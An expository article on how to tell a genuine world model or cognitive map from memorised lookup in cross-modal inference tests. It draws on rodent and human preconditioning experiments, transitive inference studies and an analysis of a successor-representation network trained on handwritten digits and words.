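# Cross-modal inference as a test of world models: telling map structure from memorised image-word pairings

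## Maps, lookup tables and what a cross-modal score can show

Cross-modal inference means going from a cue in one modality, such as a picture, to the matching item in another, such as a word, without having been taught that connection. Psychologists test animals and people for it with methods such as sensory preconditioning, in which A is paired with B, B is later paired with an outcome, and the experimenter observes the response to A alone. Researchers can give an AI model a similar task. If the model answers correctly, it may have inferred the missing connection from a structured internal map of how things relate, or it may have retrieved a memorised picture-word pairing. Many tests give the same score in both cases.

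### Maps in animals and people

In the 1940s, the American psychologist Edward Tolman argued that animals form internal maps, against the prevailing view that they learn only links between stimuli and responses. Some of the evidence was older. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) describe how rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, yet rushed to the right spot when the experimenters later put them back hungry or thirsty. The rats had learned where the food and water were before they had any use for them.

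In Tolman's best-known demonstration, the sunburst maze of 1946, rats learned a roundabout route to food. Tolman and two colleagues then blocked that route and opened a fan of 18 new paths, one of which led almost straight to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats whose choices they counted, 19 (36%) took it. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, collected 47 experiments with this kind of maze, including the original, and found above-chance shortcutting in only 17% of them. In 32%, the animals preferred the paths next to the one they had learned. In one replication with people, the group that took the shortcut most often was no better at pointing to the goal than the other groups. So neither passing nor failing this test shows whether the subject has a map. Duvelle and Grieves do not think this refutes the cognitive map, which much other evidence supports.

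Part of that evidence comes from single nerve cells. In 1971 John O'Keefe found "place cells" in the rat's hippocampus, each active when the animal was at a particular place in a room (Nobel Assembly, 2014). In 2005 May-Britt and Edvard Moser identified "grid cells" in the nearby entorhinal cortex, each active at many places that together form a hexagonal grid. These cells give the brain something like a coordinate system.

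A cognitive map is an internal representation of how items relate that supports correct answers about relations never directly experienced. *Metric information in cognitive maps* uses a similar criterion. It defines a route as a sequence of actions connecting known places, and counts route knowledge as a map once the animal can infer new routes and shortcuts from the segments it has learned.

The items need not be places. Tolman already suspected this, and Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps*, review later evidence that the same brain regions are active when people reason about abstract relations. The most relevant study is *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex* by Garvert, Dolan and Behrens (2017). They showed 23 people long sequences of objects during an unrelated button-pressing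 task. The order followed a hidden graph (a set of items with links between some of them), so each object was linked to the one before. Nobody reported noticing any structure. The next day, the participants saw seven of the objects in random order in a brain scanner. The entorhinal response to an object increased with the number of links separating it on the graph from the object shown just before.

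Closeness in time during training could have produced the same pattern, so Garvert and colleagues included both the number of links between objects and the average time between them in one regression. The number of links predicted the signal (p = 0.003) and the average time did not (p = 0.22). This is a modest sort of map, because the best-fitting measure was a weighted sum of the objects likely to come next, and they saw no sign that the brain had laid the objects out in ordinary geometric space.

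### What "world model" means

AI researchers use the term "world model" in two senses. The survey *World Models* (2026) uses it for a predictive model of how an environment changes over time and how the changes depend on an agent's actions. The other sense refers to what a network comes to represent internally while training on another task, such as predicting the next word. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) say that a network contains a world model in this sense if a simple function, typically a linear one, can read a simplified state of the world off the network's internal activity. They add conditions to keep the definition from being trivial. An equally simple function should not be able to recover the same state from the raw input, because then the network would have had nothing to learn, or from the output, because then the task itself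 would have forced the result. And if the world model matters to what the network does, altering the internal state should change the output to match.

A cognitive map is a world model in this second sense, one whose content is relations between items.

Li and colleagues deliberately leave accuracy out of the definition. They point out that a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and that calling this a model of the game would be unhelpful. A high score doesn't even require a table. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 disks high and a player that always picks a column at random. More than 99% of its moves are legal because columns are almost never full, yet the player has no information about the board.

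This is a real problem for any test that scores answers, including cross-modal tests. Lookup means answering by retrieving a stored training pairing, or the one nearest to the cue, without using relations between items. A lookup table can return only what training put into it, so a tester who controls the training can get around the problem by asking for a pairing that was left out.

### How pictures and words meet in one model

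A network computes with numbers, so an encoder first turns each picture or sentence into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that similar inputs get similar lists. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides such a model into a visual encoder, a language model that generates the answer, and a mechanism that lets the language model use the visual embeddings. In the standard design, described in *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), the visual encoder produces an embedding for each small patch of the image, and a projector converts these embeddings into the form the language model takes as input.

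Developers build most current vision-language models by updating the vision encoder and the language model together on multimodal data. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, tried the older and cheaper method at a new scale. They left a vision encoder and a text-only language model of 743 billion parameters unchanged and trained only a projector of 50 million parameters between them. The combined system scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, and 42.3% on the same questions without the images. Random guessing gives 12.2%, so most of the improvement over guessing did not depend on the images. A test of cross-modal inference must also rule out correct answers that don't require the image. Invented words help, because a language model has no prior knowledge of which picture an invented word belongs to.

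The encoder's training data matters just as much. Some encoders learn from image-text pairs, often millions or billions of them from the web. The usual method, contrastive training, moves a picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions, until pictures and texts share one space. CLIP and SigLIP, two of the most widely used vision encoders, were trained in this way. For such a model, naming a familiar object in a photograph is close to recalling something it was taught. Other encoders learn from images alone or text alone. Their embeddings have no common coordinates, so the fortieth number in a picture's embedding has nothing to do with the fortieth number in a word's. Any correspondence must then come from pairings that someone supplies later, or from structure that the two sets of embeddings happen to share. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025),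 in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, found that shared structure alone is enough to solve many small matching problems, so even the embeddings of separately trained encoders may already contain some of the answer to a test.

### Seven stations

The rest of this section uses an invented railway with seven stations as an example. The stations are a central junction J, a branch with one station (A1), a branch with two (B1, then B2 at the end) and a branch with three (C1, C2, then C3 at the end). Each station has a picture and an invented word.

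| Station | Position | Picture | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | junction | kettle | tovi |
| A1 | only station on its branch | drum | plenk |
| B1 | next to the junction | ladder | dasso |
| B2 | end of the two-station branch | shell | murel |
| C1 | next to the junction | glove | kifa |
| C2 | middle of the three-station branch | clock | yorp |
| C3 | end of the three-station branch | tree | wendit |

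The model never receives the map. It receives walks through the pictures, such as drum, kettle, glove, clock, glove, in which each picture belongs to a station next to the previous one. It also receives walks through the words, such as murel, dasso, tovi, plenk. The two kinds of walk are separate and never synchronised, because shared timing would reveal the pairings. A picture's appearance and a word's spelling are unrelated to position. The model also receives a few pairings, which are training examples that present a picture together with its word. Suppose there are two, kettle with *tovi* and tree with *wendit*. The other five are withheld pairings, which are left out of training and which the model must infer at test.

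Cross-modal inference accuracy is the share of test cues in one modality for which the model gives the correct item in another. Here the cues are pictures and the items are words.

In the picture walks, the clock is one link from the tree and two from the kettle. In the word walks, only *yorp* is one link from *wendit* and two from *tovi*, the words taught for tree and kettle. A model with a map of the pictures and a map of the words can line the two up at the taught pairings and infer that *yorp* is the word for the clock. Drum and ladder are both one link from the kettle and four from the tree, but the line ends at the drum and continues beyond the ladder, so the word for the drum must be *plenk*, which is also at the end of a line. All five withheld words can be worked out this way, because the branches differ in length and no two stations are interchangeable.

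A lookup system has stored two pictures, each with its word. Shown the clock, it finds the more similar of the two, perhaps the kettle, and answers *tovi*. It will be wrong on every withheld picture, because the right word is not in any stored pairing. A complete map would therefore get all five withheld pairings right, and lookup would get none. A system that also avoids the words already taken, and guesses among the remaining five, would get one right on average. The taught pairings cannot distinguish a map from lookup, because both would get them right. If the tester had taught six of the seven pairings and then tested all seven, lookup would score 86% without any map.

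Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, make the same point about walks on a graph. A learner that has experienced every transition can predict perfectly by memorising them all, without any grasp of structure. One that already knows the general structure only needs to have visited every item; in their example, 18 steps are enough to infer all 42 links. Their model, a neural network based on the hippocampus and its surroundings, does this by keeping its code for position in the structure separate from its memory of what is at each position. The station test requires something similar, since the same structure has to work with two sets of contents.

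### Between the table and the map

Few real systems are likely to be pure maps or pure lookup tables. A model might store only the immediate neighbours of each picture and each word, and never follow a chain of links. It could still match the clock to *yorp*, because the clock is the tree's only neighbour, and the drum to *plenk*, because the drum is the only neighbour of the kettle that has no other neighbour. The shell has a single neighbour, which is neither the kettle nor the tree. No other withheld picture fits that description, and *murel* is the only withheld word that does, so the model can match those too. It can't tell the ladder from the glove, because each is next to the kettle and has one other neighbour without a taught word, and distinguishing them requires looking past that neighbour. If the model guesses between the two, it averages four correct out of five, so a model can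 score 80% on withheld pairings without having an overall map.

Something like this happens in large networks. Vafa and colleagues trained language-model-style networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the predicted next turns were legal, and a linear readout of the networks' internal activity recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time. Yet the street map they reconstructed from one network's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. Li and colleagues likewise expect many networks to combine a partial world model with assorted rules of thumb, as studies of a network trained on the board game Othello have found. Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, let people explore an unfamiliar environment freely. They concluded that what participants learned resembles a network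 of connected places with local distances, rather than a complete map, though it was enough for them to take routes they had never travelled.

There is some reason to expect trained models to start out closer to lookup tables than to maps. Lampinen and colleagues describe how a language model that learns "Plato taught Aristotle" in training can answer whom Plato taught but often fails to answer who taught Aristotle, although it makes the inference easily when the sentence is in its prompt. It would therefore matter whether a model gets the station walks in training or in its prompt.

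The kind of walk used for training also matters. In the taxi study, the network trained on shortest routes produced valid trips 99% of the time, but only 8% when each turn had a one-in-ten chance of being replaced by a random legal one. The network trained on random walks still completed 97% of its trips when half the turns were replaced. But for half of the positions tested, it did not treat two routes to the same place as allowing the same onward journeys.

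## How animals and people are tested for inference across the senses

The station test withholds a pairing and checks whether a model can work it out from other things it has learned. Psychologists have tested animals in much the same way for decades. Leir and Gardner (2025), in *Integrating past experiences*, trace the three-stage form of sensory preconditioning to a 1939 paper by W. J. Brogden. Barron, Reeve and colleagues (2020), in *Neuronal Computation Underlying Inferential Reasoning in Humans and Mice*, used a version well suited to comparison with AI models. They gave nearly the same task to 22 people and 24 mice, with cues that crossed from hearing to sight. They also recorded brain activity and, in some mice, switched off part of the hippocampus during the test.

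### A sound, a light and a drop of sugar

In the first stage, a mouse in a square box heard one of two pure tones for 10 seconds, and then one of two panels of coloured lights came on for 8 seconds. Each tone always preceded the same panel, and no food or drink followed. Each mouse had 120 trials a day for six days, about 360 for each sound-light pair. In the second stage, which took four or five days, the lights came on without the tones. A dispenser released a drop of sugar solution after one panel and a drop of water after the other. In the third stage, the mice heard the tones with no lights or drops. Barron and colleagues measured how long each mouse spent near the dispenser in the 20 seconds after each tone.

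People did the task in a virtual room modelled on the box. They collected silver coins worth 20 pence instead of sugar, and worthless woodchips instead of water. To keep the task from being too easy, Barron and colleagues gave them 80 sounds to learn, each paired with one of only four visual patterns, two for coins and two for woodchips. Participants moved on once they could match at least half of the sounds to the right pattern. Guessing would match a quarter.

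The mice learned two links directly, from sound to light and from light to outcome. They had to infer the link from sound to outcome, because the experimenters never presented those two together. If they had, a mouse could have simply remembered that sugar followed the tone. For the same reason, the mice got no sugar after the tones in the test. Animals gradually stop responding to a cue when no reward follows it, so Barron and colleagues split the test into blocks and reminded the mice between blocks which light came before sugar.

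The second tone is needed because a visit to the dispenser is weak evidence by itself. A hungry mouse might go there after any noise, or treat every cue in the box as a sign of sugar. In either case, it would go there equally often after both tones. The score is therefore the time spent near the dispenser after the tone linked to sugar, minus the time spent there after the tone linked to water. Barron and colleagues also drew the pairings at random for each subject, so that if mice naturally found a high tone and a green light alike, the resemblance would help some of them and mislead others.

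Both species passed the test. People chose to visit the coin box more often after sounds linked to coins (p < 0.001), and mice spent more time near the dispenser after the tone linked to sugar (p = 0.005). In both species, the sounds produced a weaker preference than the lights did, which would be expected if the response to a sound depends on two links, since either can fail.

### What the hippocampus was doing

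In people, the hippocampus was more active on trials they got right than on trials they got wrong. Barron and colleagues then tested in mice whether inference required the hippocampus. They gave cells in CA1, one area of the hippocampus, a light-sensitive protein that let a laser silence them, and turned the laser on for half of the test trials. The mice preferred the right tone when the laser was off (p < 0.001) but showed no significant preference when it was on (p = 0.794). The evidence for a difference between the two conditions was weaker (p = 0.029), but the laser had no such effect on control mice whose cells carried only a fluorescent marker. Silencing CA1 while the mice watched the light panels left their preference for the sugar light intact. They could evidently still see, move, want sugar and remember what the light meant, so the impairment was specific to the inferred link.

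In both people and mice, the pattern of hippocampal activity during a sound resembled the pattern for the light paired with that sound more than the pattern for other lights, but only on correct trials. Barron and colleagues checked this against a permutation null, the range of scores obtained when the sound labels are randomly shuffled. The real score was higher than expected from shuffling in people (p = 0.005) and in mice (p < 0.001). In mice, cells that responded to the light also tended to fire just after cells that responded to the sound, matching the order of the first stage, although no light was on. The hippocampus showed no sign of the outcome at that moment, but in people, activity matching the outcome appeared in the medial prefrontal cortex and the midbrain.

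When a mouse rests, its hippocampus produces short bursts of activity called sharp-wave ripples, in which cells often replay earlier experience. Between the first four recording days and the last four, cells for the sound and cells for the sugar became more likely to fire in the same burst, even when no recorded cell for the connecting light fired. The increase occurred only for the rewarded set. Barron and colleagues interpret this as a stored shortcut from sound to sugar. The task therefore produced signs of both recalling the light when the sound comes on and linking the sound to the outcome in advance.

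### Routes to a correct response

There are at least four ways to respond correctly to the sound, and they lead to different predictions.

| Route | How the response comes about | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Chaining | At test, the sound recalls the light, and the light recalls the outcome | Disrupting the memories at test removes the response; a new outcome for the light carries over to the sound at once |
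| Association formed in the second stage | The light silently recalls the sound just as the outcome arrives, which links sound and outcome | Disrupting the memory of the sound during the second stage removes the response |
| Shortcut stored during rest | Replay after training links sound and outcome | Extra replay improves inference; a new outcome for the light does not carry over at once |
| Similarity between cues | The subject responds to anything that resembles the conditioned cue | The response appears without any sound-light pairing |

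Similarity is the easiest explanation to exclude. Wong, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of sensory and fear memories in the rat medial temporal lobe*, exposed four groups of rats to a sound and a light. For two groups, the light immediately followed the sound. The other two received the same number of sounds and lights, but several minutes apart. All the rats then learned that the light preceded a mild foot shock, and they later froze about equally at the light. At the sound, the rats with paired training froze much more than those without it. If resemblance between the sound and the light were the cause, the sound would have frightened both sets of rats. Leir and Gardner point out that the roles of sound and light were swapped for half of the rats in each group, in case one cue was more alarming than the other.

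This control sometimes reveals a false success. In *Dorsal hippocampus mediates light–tone associations in male mice*, Pinho, Ramon-Duaso and colleagues (2025) trained mice with a light and a tone and then paired the light with shock. One control group never had the light and tone together, and another never received a shock. Male mice froze at the tone only if they had experienced it together with the light. Female mice froze at the tone either way, so without the unpaired group their freezing would have looked like inference. They froze even when the researchers left the light out of the shock sessions, which meant the tone could not be linked to shock through the light. The females may also have made the inference, but their general fear would have hidden it.

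### At the test, or before it?

Chaining and an association formed in the second stage are harder to tell apart, because both need the sound-light link and both produce fear of the sound. To separate them, researchers have to interfere with the brain at different times. In *'Online' integration of sensory and fear memories*, Wong, Westbrook and Holmes (2019) silenced the perirhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus that stores the sound-light memory, while rats learned that the light preceded shock. The rats later feared the light but not the sound. The sound-light and light-shock memories should both have survived, so chaining should still have worked. Rats must therefore normally connect the sound with the shock during the second stage.

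That experiment used eight sound-light pairings. In the 2025 study, Wong and colleagues compared eight pairings with 32. Just before the light-shock session, they infused the perirhinal cortex with a drug that blocks the NMDA receptors it needs to form such associations. The drug sharply reduced later fear of the sound after eight pairings (p = 0.001) but had no detectable effect after 32 (p = 0.275). They then disconnected the perirhinal cortex from the amygdala, where the fear memory forms, just before the test. This reduced fear of the sound in rats that had received 32 pairings (p = 0.011) but not in rats that had received eight (p = 0.670). Fear of the light was normal throughout.

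So the amount of training changed how the rats made the inference, though they passed the test either way. Wong and colleagues suggest that a rat with little training knows only that the sound and light go together, so it thinks of the sound when the light is paired with the shock. On their account, a rat with more training learns that the sound comes first, so the light no longer reminds it of the sound, but the sound strongly reminds it of the light. They had not yet tested this explanation, which predicts a different result if the light comes first in stage one. The explanation fits the recordings by Barron and colleagues, whose mice had about 360 exposures to each pair and showed hippocampal activity at test that looked like chaining, although mice working for sugar may differ from frightened rats.

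A purely behavioural test can also reveal an association formed before the test. In *Mediated configural learning in rats*, rats drank two mixtures, flavour A with X and flavour B with Y, and experimenters then paired X with illness. The rats later drank less of A mixed with X than of B mixed with X. A chain from A through X to illness can't explain the difference, because both drinks contained X, which could remind the rats of illness directly. The rats had apparently remembered the whole A-X mixture when X was paired with illness.

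The first cue might also become attractive in the second stage without making the animal expect food. *Preconditioned cues have no value* (Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum, 2017) tested this by letting rats press levers to hear cues. The rats had first learned that cue A preceded B and cue C preceded D, and then that only B predicted sugar pellets. They pressed for B more than for D, but no more for A than for C. When the cues played without a lever press, the rats went to the food port more during A than during C. In a second experiment, rats learned that B predicted food before they learned that A preceded B, and these rats did press for A. The preconditioned cue therefore made rats look for food, but did not become something they would work to hear. Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves open when the link between A and food was formed.

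### A shortcut that goes out of date

Shearer, Rawson and colleagues (2025), in *Memory reactivation during rest forms shortcuts in a cognitive map*, tested in people whether the activity during rest affects later choices, which Barron and colleagues had not done. Their participants learned 12 sets of three cues, again linking sound to picture and picture to outcome. Café music played during training on half the material and jungle music during the other half. For the next hour they did a jigsaw puzzle while one of the two soundtracks played. The soundtrack was meant to prompt the brain to reactivate the material learned with it.

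Participants then inferred outcomes more accurately for the sounds whose music they had heard during rest (p = 0.013), but their memory for the direct sound-picture links was no better (p = 0.470). Most people knew those links almost perfectly, which left little room to improve, but the lower-scoring half showed no benefit either. Rest seems to have added something beyond the two direct links.

If the addition was a shortcut, it should become wrong when the outcomes change. Shearer and colleagues reversed the outcomes of half the pictures and retested people without a rest in between. The advantage of the reactivated sounds disappeared where the outcome had changed and remained where it had not. Even when people answered correctly, they looked at the old outcome more often for reactivated sounds. In a later test with the pictures on the screen, they spent less time looking at the connecting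 pictures for those sounds. These results fit a shortcut that competes with an updated chain. But the main tests were one-tailed, so they could detect a difference only in the predicted direction, and the study did not measure replay. Most answers remained correct after the reversal, so people could usually still follow the chain.

### Links learned before anything matters

Chaining, second-stage associations and shortcuts all start from a link that the subject learned between two cues when neither led to anything. Sadacca, Wied and colleagues (2018), in *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference*, found such links in single cells. They recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that researchers often associate with the value of rewards. During the recordings, 21 rats heard sound A followed by B and sound C followed by D, without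 receiving food. Across 266 cells, responses to the two sounds of a pair were strongly correlated (0.74 and 0.75), while responses to sounds from different pairs were not (0.16 and 0.23).

The correlation depended little on how close in time the measurements were, which suggests that cells did not respond alike to two sounds merely because one came right after the other. Between the first and second day, a classifier using the cells' activity also became more likely to mistake a sound for its partner (p = 0.009). After B had come to predict food, the rats searched for food more during A than during C, though narrowly (p = 0.044), and only 14 of the 21 showed the effect. All four cues were sounds, so the study is evidence about learning links without reward, not about inference across the senses.

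The brain regions needed for the task do seem to depend on which senses are involved. Talk, Grasby and colleagues (2016), in *Preconditioning of Spatial and Auditory Cues*, note that damage to the hippocampus impairs sensory preconditioning with sounds and lights but not with tastes. *Excitotoxic lesions of the perirhinal cortex leave intact rats' gustatory sensory preconditioning* reports that preconditioning with tastes also survives damage to the perirhinal cortex. But these experiments differ in other ways too. When Talk and colleagues played a sound once at one corner of a platform and later paired it with shock, rats with hippocampal damage failed to avoid that corner until the sound came back on. In an earlier experiment they discuss, rats with similar damage could still link two sounds with two places after several days of training, and failed only when the right answer also depended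 on the time of day.

Even studies that use lights and sounds disagree about when inference needs the hippocampus. Pinho and colleagues found that silencing the dorsal hippocampus during the light-tone pairings abolished the inferred fear, while silencing it just before the test had no effect. Barron and colleagues found that silencing hippocampal area CA1 during the test abolished the inferred preference in mice. Pinho and colleagues presented the light and tone together rather than in sequence, and used shock rather than sugar. Either difference might explain the conflicting results. An active hippocampus is therefore not a reliable sign of inference, and an animal that responds correctly while its hippocampus is silenced may still be inferring.

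### Ranking without reasoning

Sensory preconditioning connects two links, while tests of transitive inference use a longer series. Transitive inference means concluding that A beats C from knowing that A beats B and B beats C. An experimenter trains an animal on neighbouring pairs from a hidden order, A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, and rewards it for choosing the higher item. The important test is B against D, which the animal has never seen together. These items are used because each was right in one training pair and wrong in another, whereas A was always right and E always wrong. *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* (2017) reports that at least 20 species have passed some version of the test. In the first animal study, squirrel monkeys did about as well as four-year-old children.

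This has often passed for reasoning about order, but much simpler learners can do it. In the associative models that *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength* (2025) describes, an item gains strength when choosing it brings reward and loses strength when it doesn't. Training can leave the five strengths in the right order by accident, and the animal just picks the stronger item. Another proposal, which *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* (2023) explains, is that some of the value of a rewarded item spreads to the item shown beside it. B appeared beside A, which always brought reward. D appeared beside C, which brought reward only some of the time. B therefore ends up worth more than D, although the animal has no idea that the items form a series. (The honey bees themselves had no preference between B and D.)

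Reward history doesn't explain every result. Camarena, García-Leal and colleagues (2018), in *Transitive Inference Remains Despite Overtraining on Premise Pair C+D-*, gave pigeons many extra trials in which C was right and D was wrong. If value spreads between paired items, the extra trials should have raised D's value, because C now brought reward much more consistently. The pigeons still preferred B to D. Macaques and people also learned the correct order despite a long run of rewards for an item near the bottom of the list.

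A learner can, however, go beyond reward history and still be very simple. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, analysed kernel ridge regression, a standard and mathematically tractable stand-in for a neural network. The learner receives two items and produces a number, positive if the first should win. Suppose that it can only add up a contribution from each item. Its output for any pair is then

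output(j, k) = r(j) − r(k),

where r is a number that it learns for each item. Training on the neighbouring pairs pushes each difference between neighbours towards 1. With five items, the values 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 satisfy this exactly. For B against D the output is 1 − (−1) = 2, which is correct and even more decisive than for a trained pair. Nobody taught the learner that "beats" is transitive. It follows from subtracting one number from another.

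Cheng and Lippl describe the whole range between this learner and its opposite with a single quantity, α. At α = 0 the learner represents the two items separately, as above. At α = 1 it represents each pair as a unit of its own. It can then memorise any set of pairs, but it is a lookup table and has no answer for a pair it hasn't seen. For values in between, the output for an untrained pair is still a difference of ranks, while the output for a trained pair is

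m × y + (1 − m) × (r(j) − r(k)),

where y is the taught answer, +1 or −1, and m, which grows with α, is the weight given to memory. A typical small network has an α of about 0.15, so it mostly ranks and memorises a little. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* (2024) likewise reports neural networks that passed perfectly although nothing in them had a transitive structure before training.

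Cheng and Lippl propose a harder test, in which the series contains an exception. The learner is taught that C beats D and D beats E, but also that E beats C. Items outside this loop still follow the general order, so B should beat F. A learner that only ranks the items can't represent the loop, though it correctly places B above F. A lookup table can store the loop but can't compare B with F. Learners between these extremes can do both, depending on exactly how they represent the items. Language models that Cheng and Lippl fine-tuned on ordered relations largely followed the transitive rule and made the kinds of systematic mistake the theory predicts.

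### Linked associations or a map

None of these successes requires a map. A mouse that responds correctly to the tone must have done more than retrieve a taught pairing, but four stored links and the ability to follow two of them in a row would be enough for everything the mice of Barron and colleagues did. A mouse that chains links this way combines two relations at the moment of choice. If it instead formed an association in the second stage, or stored a shortcut during rest, it only has to retrieve one link at test. The mouse made that link itself, but using it is much like lookup, and it can go out of date in the same way. Barron and colleagues and Shearer and colleagues both describe their results in terms of a cognitive map, which is fair in the broad sense, since the subjects got an untaught relation right. But their tasks can't distinguish a map from a few linked associations, and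 the same will be true of a test that teaches a vision-language model two links and tests it on the third.

Transitive inference comes closer in one respect, because a ranking places every item relative to every other and is therefore a one-dimensional map, provided that reward history doesn't explain the choices. But the additive learner would produce a ranking from almost any set of pairs, whether or not the items really had an order. Choosing correctly between B and D is therefore poor evidence that the learner discovered the order.

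In the railway example, a chain of learned links leads from the drum to the kettle, from the kettle to *tovi*, and from *tovi* to three words, *plenk*, *dasso* and *kifa*. The model has to compare positions to choose *plenk*, because following the links gives no reason to prefer it over the other two.

Two kinds of result are better evidence for a map in this fuller sense. One is an effect that varies gradually with distance over several links, such as the entorhinal signal that Garvert and colleagues measured. The other is correct inference about entirely new items on the first attempt. After training on many ordered lists, the model built by Whittington and colleagues could immediately identify which item in a new list stood three places above another. They argue that this is possible only with learned knowledge of the structure.

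Rats may do something similar. In *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* (2026), rats that had already learned a framework of cues and goals learned new cue-goal pairs unusually fast. On correct trials, their hippocampal activity while they sampled a new cue predicted the right goal, but this could reflect a newly stored cue-goal link. The speed of learning is better evidence, because a rat that stored each pair separately would gain nothing from the framework.

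## A network that scored over 90 per cent, and what the score measured

Some AI researchers have tried to build a cognitive map into a network and test whether it could infer words from pictures. Stoewer, Schilling and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Cognitive Maps based on Neural Networks trained on Successor Representations*, trained networks on pictures of digits and the matching words, using a method that neuroscientists use to model the hippocampus. Given new pictures without words, the best network inferred the right word 93% of the time. The abstract of the journal version, *Multi-modal cognitive maps for language and vision based on neural successor representations* (Stöwer, Schilling and colleagues, 2025), also gives a figure of over 90%. But a system that only looks up the most similar stored picture scores about as well.

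### Two arms and a memory

The pictures come from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The words are the ten digits from 0 to 9. Stoewer and colleagues took a 300-number embedding for each word from spaCy, a language-processing library.

The network has two arms. One passes the image through ten layers of a type suited to pictures, and the other passes the word embedding through five simpler layers. Six further layers combine the results. The final output is a list of weights, one for each training example, rather than a digit or a word. A network trained on 1,000 images therefore produces 1,000 weights, which add up to one. The weights are meant to be large for training examples related to the input. Stoewer and colleagues trained ten such networks, on between 1,000 and 10,000 images.

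During training, the network received only the word in 30% of cases, only the image in 35%, and both in the remaining 35%. This taught it to handle inputs with one modality missing.

To fill in the missing modality, Stoewer and colleagues multiplied the network's output by what they call the memory matrix, which is the training data itself, images and words together. The multiplication takes each stored example in proportion to its weight and adds them all up. They describe the output as a "weighted pointer" to the training data. For words the sum is simple, because every stored picture of a 3 comes with the same word:

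recovered word = P(0) × w(0) + P(1) × w(1) + … + P(9) × w(9),

where w(3) is the embedding of the word for 3, and P(3) is the total weight on all stored pictures of a 3. It makes no difference which of the 3s receive the weight.

### The successor representation

The network's target output for each training example was a row from a table called the successor representation. According to *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), this representation dates from 1993 and suits an agent whose surroundings stay the same while the rewards change. Such an agent benefits from knowing, for each state, which others it is likely to visit soon. Neuroscientists later proposed that place cells in the hippocampus carry this information.

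The calculation starts from a table T of transition probabilities, in which T(s, s′) is the probability that state s′ comes next after state s. Multiplying T by itself gives T², the probabilities two steps ahead, and so on. The successor representation, M, adds up the probabilities for all future steps and gives later ones less weight:

M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + … = Σ γᵗTᵗ

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The term I corresponds to t = 0, when the current state is still the starting state. M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ when starting from s, with later visits counting for less.

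Suppose each step of a walk on the seven-station railway goes to a random neighbouring station and γ is 0.5. For a walk that starts at the tree, the first four terms add up to 1.13 for the tree, 0.59 for the clock, 0.13 for the glove and 0.03 for the kettle. The values fall with distance along the branch, although T contains only links between immediate neighbours. In the study by Garvert and colleagues, the measure that best fitted the brain signal was a sum of this kind.

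The group had already used the method on similar tasks in *Neural network based successor representations to form cognitive maps* (Stoewer, Schlieker and colleagues, 2022). In one task, T linked each square of a 10 × 10 room to the squares around it, and the network learned an M almost identical to the true one. In another, T followed the grammar of a toy language with 40 words, in which pronouns follow question words and verbs follow pronouns. T does not link question words to verbs, but M does, because it includes the two-step transitions in T².

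### Ten islands

For the digits, Stoewer and colleagues defined T differently. The states are the training examples. T(s, s′) is 1/n if s and s′ show the same digit, where n is the number of training examples of that digit, and 0 otherwise. After a 3, the next state is always a randomly chosen 3.

With this T, looking further ahead adds nothing. A two-step path from one 3 to another can go through any of the n stored 3s, and each of these paths has a probability of 1/n × 1/n. Adding up the n paths gives

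T²(s, s′) = n × (1/n) × (1/n) = 1/n = T(s, s′).

For two different digits, both T and T² contain zero. So T² = T, and all higher powers equal T as well. For any γ below 1, the sum becomes

M = I + (γ + γ² + γ³ + …)T = I + (γ/(1 − γ))T.

Stoewer and colleagues do not state which γ they used, but M has this form in any case. (At γ = 1 the infinite sum has no finite value. Stopping after ten steps, as the group did in an earlier study, gives I + 10T.)

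For each training example, M therefore records only which example it is and which others show the same digit. Carvalho and colleagues start counting at the next state instead of the present one, which removes I. By their definition, the successor representation of the digits is T multiplied by a constant, so it contains no information beyond the digit labels.

M contains no relation between different digits. The number 3 comes just before 4, and a handwritten 4 can look a lot like a 9, but M gives both pairs a zero. Someone could therefore swap the labels of all the 3s and all the 8s, and the relations would stay the same, apart from small differences in how many examples each digit has. A relabelling that leaves all relations unchanged is called a symmetry of the map, and structure alone cannot tell the two labellings apart. M fits all 3,628,800 ways of assigning the ten words to the ten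 digits equally well. On the railway, only one of the 5,040 ways of assigning the seven words to the seven pictures preserves all the links.

In earlier work, Stoewer and colleagues changed γ to produce maps at several scales, from individual items to broad classes. They report that they could not do this with the digits, and the formula may also explain why. Here γ only changes how much weight an example gets compared with the rest of its own island, so no value of γ could gather the digits into larger groups.

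### Near zero on one measure, 75% on another

Stoewer and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways and got very different results. On the successor labels, the network with 1,000 training images reached about 40% accuracy on its training data after 1,000 passes and over 90% after 5,000. Its accuracy on new images stayed near 0%, rising to about 5% when they used T as the target instead of M. In the cross-modal test, a network trained on 1,000 images inferred the right word for 75% of test images, and one trained on 10,000 did so for 93%.

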